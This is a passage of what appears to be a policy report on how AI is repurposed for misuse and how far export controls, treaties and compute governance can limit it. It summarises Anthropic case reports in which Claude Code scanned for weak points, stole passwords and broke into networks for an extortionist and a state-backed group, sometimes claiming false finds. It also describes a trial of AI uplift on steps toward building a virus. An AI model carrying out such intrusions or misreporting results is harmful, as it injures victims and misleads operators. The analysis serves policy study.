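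In BCG's own data, the gain shrinks from late 2022. Lang and colleagues attribute this to slower hiring by technology companies and less movement of AI workers worldwide, rather than to the recent changes in American policy, which came more than two years after the decline began. They expected those changes to do little harm to the general workforce but worried about the effect on future top researchers. Foreign nationals earned 55% of American doctorates in computer science and mathematics in 2023.

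The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has since made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants. These policies mainly affect where people with the skills to repurpose AI work. An engineer who would once have moved from Bangalore to California can adapt a model just as well in Bangalore.

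### How many people can adapt a model?

Estimates of the number of AI specialists in the United States range from 14,000 to 488,000, depending on who is counted. The lowest figure, which 凤凰网 attributes to the data company Digital Science, covers active AI researchers, of whom China has 51,000. The highest is BCG's count of workers with AI skills. Stanford's count of authors and inventors is about 220,000.

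BCG's definition is probably closest to the skill that repurposing needs, but comparable figures for other countries are hard to find. The table shows Stanford's counts alongside a ranking of countries by number of developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. The ranking comes from It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*.

| Country | Rank by GitHub developers, 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 |
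|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 220,520 |
| India | 2 | 50,460 |
| China | 3 | Not covered |
| Brazil | 4 | 11,100 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 34,370 |
| Japan | 6 | 6,280 |
| Germany | 7 | 48,520 |
| Indonesia | 8 | Not listed |
| Russia | 9 | Not listed |
| Canada | 10 | 31,450 |

Brazil, Indonesia and Russia have very large numbers of programmers but no leading AI laboratory. India had 27 million developers on GitHub by April 2026, according to IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026), and they had made more than 7.5 million contributions to open-source AI projects.

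There are fewer skilled programmers than accounts, because many accounts belong to students and some people have more than one. But even if only one Indian account in a thousand belonged to somebody who could fine-tune a model, a deliberately low guess, that would be 27,000 people.

Counting commits, which are saved changes to code, instead of accounts gives a similar picture. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, from the United Nations intellectual property agency WIPO, attributes 22% of commits in 2025 to the United States and about 9% to India. The top 15 economies account for about two-thirds. However, commits are becoming a worse measure of human skill because AI agents can write and save changes themselves. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports a record number of commits as developers build software with these agents.

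AI agents also make adaptation easier for people with little training. The agents can write the fine-tuning script, read the error messages and fix the mistakes. Choosing suitable examples and judging whether the new model works well still take some knowledge of the field, but someone who wants to misuse the model needs that knowledge anyway.

### Why people are harder to control than goods

An engineer can teach a colleague a skill without shipping anything that customs officers could inspect. Unlike a chip that a company sells, the skill stays with the engineer who teaches it, and the colleague can then teach it to others.

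Much of the knowledge is also public. In 2015 Kaiming He and three other Chinese researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a method for training much deeper neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. The paper became the most cited of the century, according to a count by *Nature* that 凤凰网 mentions, and nearly every generative model uses the idea. Kaiming He now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. No export rule could have assigned the knowledge to one country, because the research was done in China for an American company and everyone could read it.

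The United States tries to control some private know-how through a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in the United States shows controlled technical information to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, so the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the information there. A chip company in California may therefore need permission before one of its designers can show certain designs to an engineer from China, even if they work in the same office.

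The rule has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to refugees or to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. It also leaves out published information and most university research meant for publication, which covers a great deal of AI. A licence governs what the company may show the engineer, but the company can't take the knowledge back when the engineer leaves. An engineer who then shares controlled information in another country could still be breaking American law, but investigators would have trouble finding out.

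The US chip controls of October 2022 required American citizens and permanent residents to get permission before helping certain advanced chip factories in China, and some left their jobs at Chinese companies soon afterwards. Such a rule can work for a small profession with a few large employers, but it would be much harder to apply to everyone who can fine-tune a model.

Courts can sometimes restrict an individual. When Liang Mong-song, a former research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, went to work for Samsung, TSMC won a court order against him, but it ran only until the end of 2015. Two years later Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes Huawei's chips.

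People can also sell their skills without travelling. North Korea has for years earned money in defiance of sanctions by placing programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In that case the worker is evading the controls, but a company or an armed group can also use remote work to hire somebody abroad without either side passing through border checks.

Restrictions on migration can backfire, because a government that drives researchers away loses their work and any chance of supervising it. The Carnegie Endowment names tighter American visa rules and the growth of the Chinese AI industry as likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed, frightened Chinese scientists in the United States. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that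 the American government had racially profiled them.

### A trial with beginners in a real laboratory

If AI could supply the missing skill, the location of skilled people would matter much less. Laboratory work is a hard test of this because so much of it depends on practice. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

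The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the AI group had roughly the help a person would get from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

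The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They included measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to work out which supplies to request. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
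|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

In the main result, shown in the first row, the groups differed by one person, which chance easily explains. Only the last row is statistically significant by the usual test. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons and this one excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions.

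Some of the other results favour AI. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. AI probably helped a little, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

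### Why AI did not help more

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, mistakes that an expert might have noticed but a beginner could not. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they requested the right materials at about the same rate.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show things that are hard to convey in text, such as what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument without contaminating a sample. Over the eight weeks, the people who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

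The trial also raises doubts about tacit knowledge as a barrier. Specialists had expected the cell task to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye. More than half of the people without AI managed it. A patient beginner with a good laboratory, free supplies and a lot of videos seems able to learn some tacit knowledge. Completing the whole sequence was much harder, with success rates of 5% and 7%.

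These low rates weaken the trial's main result. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial can't show that AI makes no difference, but it makes a very large effect from those models unlikely.

The trial was in some ways easier than real misuse, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. It was also harder in some ways, because they couldn't ask a human for help or study between sessions, as a determined group could.

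The main reason not to rely on the result in December 2026 is that the models are out of date. Participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so anyone can now download a model more capable than most of those the participants had. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

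A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about sequences and supplies, but it is less clear whether it could teach someone to handle cells. It might need live video to correct mistakes as they happen, and 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded a photograph. Better models may help trained scientists more than beginners, since a scientist can recognise a bad answer.

### Criminals who used Claude

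The evidence from cybercrime is very different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) gives more detail on the extortion operation in which Claude helped choose the data to steal and set the ransoms. The operator used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code also searched for weak points, collected passwords and broke into networks.

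Most ransomware gangs lock their victims' files, but this operator threatened to publish them instead. The Japan Times (2025) reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, while Anthropic writes that some exceeded $500,000. Neither reports how many victims paid.

Anthropic thinks such an attack would otherwise have taken a team. But it also calls the operator sophisticated, so the case mainly shows that AI let one capable criminal do the work of several. Two other cases from the same summer are better evidence that AI can replace skill.

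In one case Anthropic reported, a seller with only basic coding ability used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes the seller could not have made the core parts work without help. The other case involved North Korea's remote workers, who used to need years of training. According to Anthropic, people who couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English were now passing technical interviews at large American companies and keeping the jobs.

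These are case reports, with no comparison group like the one in the laboratory trial. Anthropic can see what people asked Claude to do, but it has to infer what they could have done without it. Its reports also cover only the misuse it detects. A company that sells AI might overstate what its product can do, although it has little to gain from being known for helping extortionists.

Even so, there is good reason to expect AI to replace more skill in hacking than in biology. Hackers work on computers, where an AI agent can run a command, read the error message and try again within seconds. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out each step, a mistake may take days to show, and the model has only the results that person reports. Drones fall somewhere in between. Guidance software can take over part of the pilot's work after less than a day of training, but someone still has to build and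 repair the aircraft.

Governments and their contractors can use the same tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which gives the August findings in full, describes a Chinese operator who used Claude at nearly every stage of an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The group had the expertise to build the system that directed Claude, so this was another case of AI helping skilled people do more.

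Anthropic found these operations by monitoring Claude and closed the accounts. No company can monitor an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer, so as more criminals switch to those models, published cases will cover a shrinking share of what they do with AI.

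## Why do controls run by a few states leave gaps?

When a few states control an ingredient, they reduce how much a banned buyer can get, but they seldom cut it to nothing. The amount the buyer can still get may be too small for a government that wants to train a frontier model, yet hundreds of thousands of times what a criminal needs.

### The coverage argument

Suppose the world has a stock K of some ingredient, such as AI chips, and the controlling states govern a share s of it. The amount outside their reach is

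(1 − s) × K

A control stops an actor only if the amount the actor needs comes close to this remainder. The need doesn't have to exceed it, because nobody can collect every chip that the controlling states miss. If an actor can gather a fraction a of the remainder, the control stops anyone whose need n is large enough that

n > a × (1 − s) × K

About 3.6 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were outside both the United States and China at the end of 2025. If the two governments cooperated and fully controlled the chips on their own territory, the share of computing power under control, s, would be 82%.

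An actor with a single server of eight chips can run almost any current open-weight model or fine-tune a mid-sized one. Eight chips are one part in 450,000 of the 3.6 million. To leave fewer than eight outside their control, the two governments would have to cover more than 99.99996% of the world's stock of 20 million. Even then, the actor could buy gaming chips, which that total excludes.

Repeating the training of Grok 4 in about seven weeks would take 300,000 chips in one data centre. That is only a twelfth of the 3.6 million, but those chips are widely scattered and mostly in use. The table assumes that an actor could gather a tenth of them, or 360,000, which would be enough. An actor who could gather only a twentieth would have 180,000, well short of the number needed.

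| Share controlled | Chips outside control | A tenth of those | Enough for the actor needing 8? | Enough for the actor needing 300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (United States alone) | 5.6 million | 560,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 82% (United States and China) | 3.6 million | 360,000 | Yes | Barely |
| 90% | 2 million | 200,000 | Yes | No |
| 99% | 200,000 | 20,000 | Yes | No |

Better coverage makes a big difference to the large actor but none to the small one. The one-tenth fraction is a guess, and the result for 300,000 chips depends heavily on it. If the fraction were a twentieth, the large actor would already be short of chips at 82% coverage.

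The share s also varies with the kind of control. It is well above 90% for new chips, almost all of which fall under American export law, but far lower for chips that buyers in other countries installed years ago.

The size of the gap also depends on the buyer. The American and Chinese shares of computing power should be added together only when both governments want to stop the buyer, such as a terrorist group. When the forbidden buyer is a Chinese company, China's chips count as part of the gap.

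The formula doesn't work for model weights, because anyone with one copy can make a million. Even if the controlling states govern 99% of the copies of a model, the other 1% is enough to supply everybody. A control on weights therefore has to prevent the first release or leak.

### When is control of one ingredient enough?

The misuse requires all four ingredients, so the controlling states can prevent it by restricting just one, provided that ingredient is scarce for the actor they want to stop. The ingredient they control best is probably advanced chips, but restricting those doesn't stop a forger who needs only a voice generator and an ordinary computer.

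A rough way to see this is to multiply the chances of getting each ingredient:

chance of success = p(model) × p(compute) × p(people) × p(materials)

An armed group that wants to misuse biology might have a 99% chance of getting a suitable model, 99% for compute, 10% for trained people and 20% for materials. Its chance of getting all four would be about 2%. A control that lowered the chance for compute by five percentage points, to 94%, would reduce the total only to about 1.9%, while lowering the chance for trained people by the same amount, to 5%, would reduce it to about 1%.

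These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that getting one ingredient doesn't make getting the others more likely. But a rich state can buy all four, while a poor group may fail to get several. Even so, a government gains most by controlling the ingredients that an actor already finds hard to obtain.

Which ingredient is scarce can also change while the law stays the same. If a future model could teach laboratory technique well, the group's chance of having people with the right skills might rise from 10% to 30%, tripling its overall chance. Stopping the group would then depend more on existing controls on materials.

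### Nuclear material and encryption software

Controls on nuclear material are the usual example of controls that work. The world has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough that somebody might be able to make a bomb. To keep the uncontrolled stock below that amount, governments have to account for more than 99.998% of the plutonium. That requirement is nearly as demanding as the one in the eight-chip case, yet no armed group is known to have obtained enough material for a nuclear weapon.

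Governments can control plutonium because very few places can make it. Reactors produce it, and separating it takes a large, expensive plant that is hard to hide. Governments own or closely supervise almost all of the stock and have their own reasons to guard it. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium, seal its containers and compare the records with what they find. It also emits radiation, which sometimes makes it easier to find.

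The controls have worked less well against states and the spread of know-how. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad despite the rule. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case without charging him.

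American companies could export weaker versions of their encryption products. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. Foreign companies sold stronger products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The American government lifted most of its export restrictions in 2000.

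The encryption controls had an effect, but much of it fell on law-abiding people. For years, many users outside the United States had weaker protection when they shopped or banked online. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys, which attackers could exploit.

Once published, open-weight models are nearly as hard to control as encryption software. Before publication they are easier to control, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and a large team, whereas a good mathematician with a computer could write an encryption program. A government that wants to control weights therefore has only a few companies to watch, but it has to act before they release the weights.

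Skilled people resemble the mathematicians of the 1990s, since they carry the knowledge with them and much of it is already public.

Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that few companies can make them. But factories produce them by the million, private companies own most of them, and a stored chip emits nothing a detector could pick up. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, further up the supply chain, are the closest match to nuclear technology. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, each is enormous, and customers depend on its engineers to keep them running.

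Drone motors and cameras are physical goods that customs officers can stop, but too many factories make them and too many ordinary customers buy them for anyone to track each one.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main export-control group, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It began in 1996, after the end of a Cold War committee that the United States and its allies had used to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members agree on common lists, but each government applies them through its own law and decides for itself whether to license a sale. A member can approve a sale that another has refused, though for sensitive goods it has to inform the others.

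The control lists cover compute and materials, including powerful computers, some chips and chipmaking equipment, thermal cameras, and long-endurance drones. They contain no general entry for AI models. They also exclude software and technology already in the public domain, so they would be hard to apply to model weights that anyone can download.

States outside the Wassenaar Arrangement include China, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states. Their absence matters less for chips than for drones. Taiwan applies much the same control lists through its own law, and the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are all members, so the supply chain for advanced chips is mostly inside or aligned with the group. But China has 80% of the market for multirotor drones and parts, so Wassenaar members supply at most 20%.

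Russia has been a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which sets shared export control lists, from the start. Changes to the lists need every member's agreement, so the Russian government can veto controls on technology that other members want to keep from its army. Agreement on new technologies became very difficult after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. From 2024 the United States and several allies responded by adopting matching national controls on items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Russia cannot veto these controls, but they apply only in the countries that adopted them.

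### The missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime covers delivery systems, which here means drones and their parts. Seven Western powers set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. It works by consensus and isn't a treaty.

The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest rules apply to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Looser rules cover smaller payloads over the same distance. A first-person-view drone of the kind used in Ukraine carries a few kilograms and typically flies perhaps 20 kilometres, far below either limit. Adding AI guidance would make it more likely to hit its target but would not extend its range.

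The Shahed, with a warhead of about 50 kilograms and a range of well over 1,000 kilometres, falls under the looser rules. But Iran, which designed it, isn't a member. Russia is a member, but members' commitments cover their exports and don't stop them from buying drones or building their own. China says it follows the guidelines but has never joined.

### European and Chinese law

European Union law makes the supplier groups' lists binding. The EU's dual-use regulation, in its current form since 2021, requires a licence to export anything on a common list that also includes the Australia Group's chemicals and biological materials. It covers some unlisted goods too, if the exporter knows or the authorities warn that they are meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. National authorities grant the licences, so a company in one member state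 may face a stricter authority than its competitor in another.

In 2025 the European Commission added advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers to the EU's export control list, partly because the veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement had prevented agreement there. The EU regulation covers compute and many materials, but it applies to exporters in the EU, not to a factory in Shenzhen that makes the same drone part. Like the Wassenaar lists, it also excludes technology in the public domain, so the French company Mistral can publish a model's weights without checking whether each person who downloads them would qualify for a licence.

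China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 come closer to covering models themselves. They list 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

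The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it doesn't cover the models that matter most for repurposing. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone can already download them. The draft's effect depends more on how officials treat new releases. It promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which still implies some role for the government. Officials could affect what the whole world can download if they use licensing to examine models before their weights are published, but the draft will have little effect on misuse if they approve everything.

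### Talks on military AI

Governments have also held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The summits concern how armies use AI and don't restrict the supply of computing power, materials or skills. Support has weakened among the strongest military powers. The United States and China both backed the 2023 document, but China didn't back the 2024 one. In 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

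Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five preparatory regional consultations held in 2025. Participants consistently raised the spread of AI-enabled capabilities to armed groups and the security of supply chains. They also thought industry had a decisive influence on military AI through design, data and maintenance. Many states preferred to negotiate with each other at the United Nations.

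The UN's longest-running talks are about autonomous weapons and take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017. In September 2026 it agreed on a text defining such weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

A review conference in November then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented negotiations. The Americans favoured voluntary norms, and the Russians argued that existing law was enough. The experts got two more years to draft an instrument, but whether it will be binding won't be decided until the end. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had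 counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Decisions under this convention need consensus, so a single country can block them, as Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority, but its resolutions on these subjects don't bind anyone. The results there look very different:

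| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Risks of AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The nuclear figures come from the United Nations. The other two come from Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, which also lists the opponents. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against both texts. Belarus also voted against the one on autonomous weapons, and China abstained on it. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and Bruun and colleagues attribute its reversal partly to the change of administration. Support has hardly changed since. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the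 total for October 2026.

The UN resolution on military AI places few demands on states. It urges them to "pursue national, regional, subregional and global efforts" (quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also set up a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States didn't attend and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Participants considered options from a ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary exchange of information, but agreed on little except to continue discussions. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported another initiative in October.

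Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would miss much of what people do with repurposed drones. The usual definition covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones would probably fall outside it, because a pilot still chooses the target. Bruun and colleagues describe a long argument over whether a weapon must perform all three functions to meet the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to require all three, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks.

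The UN also handles civilian and military AI in separate processes. Its new 40-expert scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military uses. Repurposing starts with a civilian system and often ends with a military use, so neither process covers all of it. At consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, some states did raise the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups.

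The table below summarises what each arrangement covers.

| Arrangement | Ingredient or activity covered | Who or what is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Compute and materials above technical limits | China, Israel, Taiwan, Singapore, the Gulf states |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, long-range drones and their parts | China, Iran, North Korea, small drones |
| EU dual-use regulation | Compute, materials and some know-how | Suppliers outside the EU, public technology |
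| China's draft controls | Models and technical know-how | Developers elsewhere, models already public |
| REAIM summits | Armies' use of AI, through voluntary principles | United States and China in 2026, armed groups |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | Use of finished weapons, with no binding rules yet | About a third of the world's states, armed groups |
| UN talks on military AI | Armies' use of AI, through discussion only | United States absent in June 2026, armed groups |

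None of the arrangements covers skilled people in general, although export laws can restrict some technical help. There are almost no restrictions on published weights.

### Why the suppliers don't act together

Supplier states disagree about whom they are trying to stop. The American government wants to keep advanced chips from China, China's drone controls are partly aimed at the United States, and Western sanctions target Russia. A country may restrict the supply of one ingredient and be barred from buying another.

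Allies also lose different amounts of business from the same control. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Netherlands gives up a lot of business when it follows American policy on chipmaking equipment. A supplier that refuses a sale may lose it to a competitor in another country, and the buyer still gets what it wanted. Agreement among suppliers is meant to prevent this, but each has an incentive to keep selling while the others refuse.

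Transit countries create another gap. Controlled goods often pass through a port or trading company in a country that hasn't banned them, where customs officers have no particular reason to enforce another government's rules. A server full of AI chips also looks much like any other server. The transit country earns money from the trade, while most of the benefit of stopping it goes to other countries.

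The average catch rate is a poor guide to how well controls work, because smugglers can choose their route. If nine transit countries each catch 90% of forbidden shipments and a tenth catches 10%, the average is 82%. But a smuggler who knows which country is weakest can ship through it and face only a 10% chance of being caught, and improving the other nine would not raise that chance.

In 2004, the UN Security Council tried to close such gaps for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control the export and transit of related materials. Many states have been slow to comply, but they can't claim that the rule applies only to members of a group they haven't joined. No equivalent rule covers AI chips or small commercial drones. The US government can threaten to restrict a transit country's own chip supply, as it did in November 2026. Such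 a threat may quickly win cooperation from a government that needs American chips, but it also gives that government a reason to look for another supplier.

### The fairness objection

Many governments without advanced AI see export controls as a way for rich countries to stay ahead. China has made this argument in the UN General Assembly since 2021, through resolutions on the peaceful use of technology. The first passed by 78 votes to 53. The Assembly adopted the latest in December 2026. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN called the majority overwhelming, and China's foreign ministry said that building technological barriers went against the popular will.

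Russia made a similar argument in November with a draft resolution on civilian AI, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the newspaper Kommersant. The Russian state news site Vesti reports that supporters say AI shouldn't be the monopoly of selected states or companies and that developing countries need more access. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a committee vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Fewer than half of those who took part supported the draft, a much weaker result than in the votes on military AI.

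China and Russia have obvious interests of their own. Both restrict exports when it suits them, and Russia has opposed binding limits on military AI while asking for open access to civilian AI. These interests don't make the objection wrong, and states with no such agenda also worry about the unequal distribution of technology. When the UN secretary-general collected views on military AI in 2025, states named widening technological gaps among the main risks. Only 31 states sent a submission, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take the lower number as a sign that fewer states had worked out a position on military AI.

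American policy has also given critics some good arguments. Most of the states subject to the chip quotas announced in January 2025, which were later abandoned, had done nothing to suggest that they would misuse the chips. President Trump later allowed sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a share of the money, which made it harder to argue that the restriction was purely about security.

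The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with a similar inequality through a bargain. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with it. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain, but they at least have a promise to appeal to. Export controls on AI offer countries that follow the rules nothing comparable.

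The objection is strongest against broad limits on chips, which affect hospitals and universities as well as armies. It is much weaker against checking who orders dangerous DNA sequences, because an honest laboratory in a poor country loses little more than time. Open-weight models are the main way countries without large data centres get advanced AI, and they are also the ingredient that export controls cover worst. Closing this gap would take away much of the access the objectors want.

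### Do incomplete controls still buy time?

Defenders of export controls usually concede that the controls leak, but argue that a leaky control still delays an opponent and makes it spend more, and that a delay can be worth having. This is a good argument when the opponent has large needs.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and the controls double the price. Eight chips would then cost $480,000 instead of $240,000. That is a real obstacle for a small gang, but the gang can avoid it by renting chips for an afternoon. A buyer who wants 300,000 chips would pay an extra $9 billion, would also have to find a site, electricity and technicians, and would have far more chances to be noticed.

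For someone training a model to a fixed level of ability, a higher price translates into a delay. The cost of reaching a given level keeps falling, so the buyer can wait until the fall cancels the increase:

delay = halving time × log₂(price multiplier)

Trends in image recognition imply that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every six and a half months. At that rate, controls that raise the cost by half would delay training by just under four months. Doubling the cost would delay it by six and a half months, and tripling it by just over ten. This assumes that controls raise the whole cost of training. In practice they mostly raise the cost of chips, so the real delay would be shorter. It would also be shorter if costs for language models are falling faster.

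A government competing at the frontier can't wait like this, because the frontier keeps moving. It has to pay the higher price again for every generation of models. Controls can therefore hold back a rival state for years, even though each delay is short. China's shortage of computing power suggests they have, although smuggled and rented chips have filled part of the gap.

Controls do not delay anyone who can download the finished model. They also do not delay political deception or most uses of small drones, because the people who misuse AI in these ways already have enough of whatever the controls restrict.

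Delaying the other side also gives it a reason to build its own supply. Foreign companies filled the market that American encryption firms couldn't serve, and Ukrainian factories now make many drone parts that they used to buy from China. Huawei has gained customers in the same way. A control may cause a delay of several years but leave the state that imposed it with less influence afterwards.

The years of delay that controls provide are useful only if people use them to prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview helped because defenders used the time to find weaknesses in software. A similar delay would help little against forged recordings, because nobody can fix voters' inability to hear that a recording is fake.

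## What could work when the ingredients are spread across the world?

Controls on chips can slow a government that wants to train frontier models, but they do little against someone who needs one chip for an afternoon. To counter that person, a government has to either act before a developer publishes dangerous weights or make hospitals, elections and public health harder to damage. Few of the proposals below have much evidence behind them yet, and they differ in which ingredient they target, how many governments they need and whom they would stop.

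### The case for governing compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for regulating AI through its chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons. It is detectable, because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a town. It is excludable, because two people can't both use the same chip at full speed, while any number can use the same algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and know how fast each one is. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. A government could therefore find out who is training large models, steer computing power towards useful work, or deny it to people who break the rules.

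Some evidence suggests that denial works when it starts early. In 2019 the American government worked with the Dutch to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, reported in 2026 that Chinese factories still can't make the densest chips at scale. The restrictions on ASML's older machines had more exceptions, and China's share of ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The committee wants tighter controls and so has an interest in this comparison, but the comparison is a good one, although some of the buying was probably stockpiling by factories that expected new rules.

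Sastry and colleagues also set limits on their own proposal, above all that it should exclude small-scale computing. They warn that badly designed rules could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power, and that some of the technology still needs basic research.

A cloud company with 100,000 H100s shows why the small-scale limit makes sense. Training Grok 4 would occupy all of its chips for about 145 days. The fine-tuning job described earlier takes only 12.5 of the 2.4 million chip-hours the company can rent out each day. To find that job, the company would have to examine nearly everything its customers do.

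Rules that exempt small jobs miss most repurposing. Defenders of compute governance can reply that someone first has to train the model that the small user adapts, and that this training is big enough to notice. A government that knows about a large training run can ask for tests before the developer releases the weights. This helps only if the government is willing to stop a release and the developer is in a participating country.

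### Checking where chips are

Most proposals for tracking chips rely on a ping. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer arrives two-thousandths of a second after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area where the chip could be. A slow network makes a chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick answer is much better evidence of the chip's location than a slow one.

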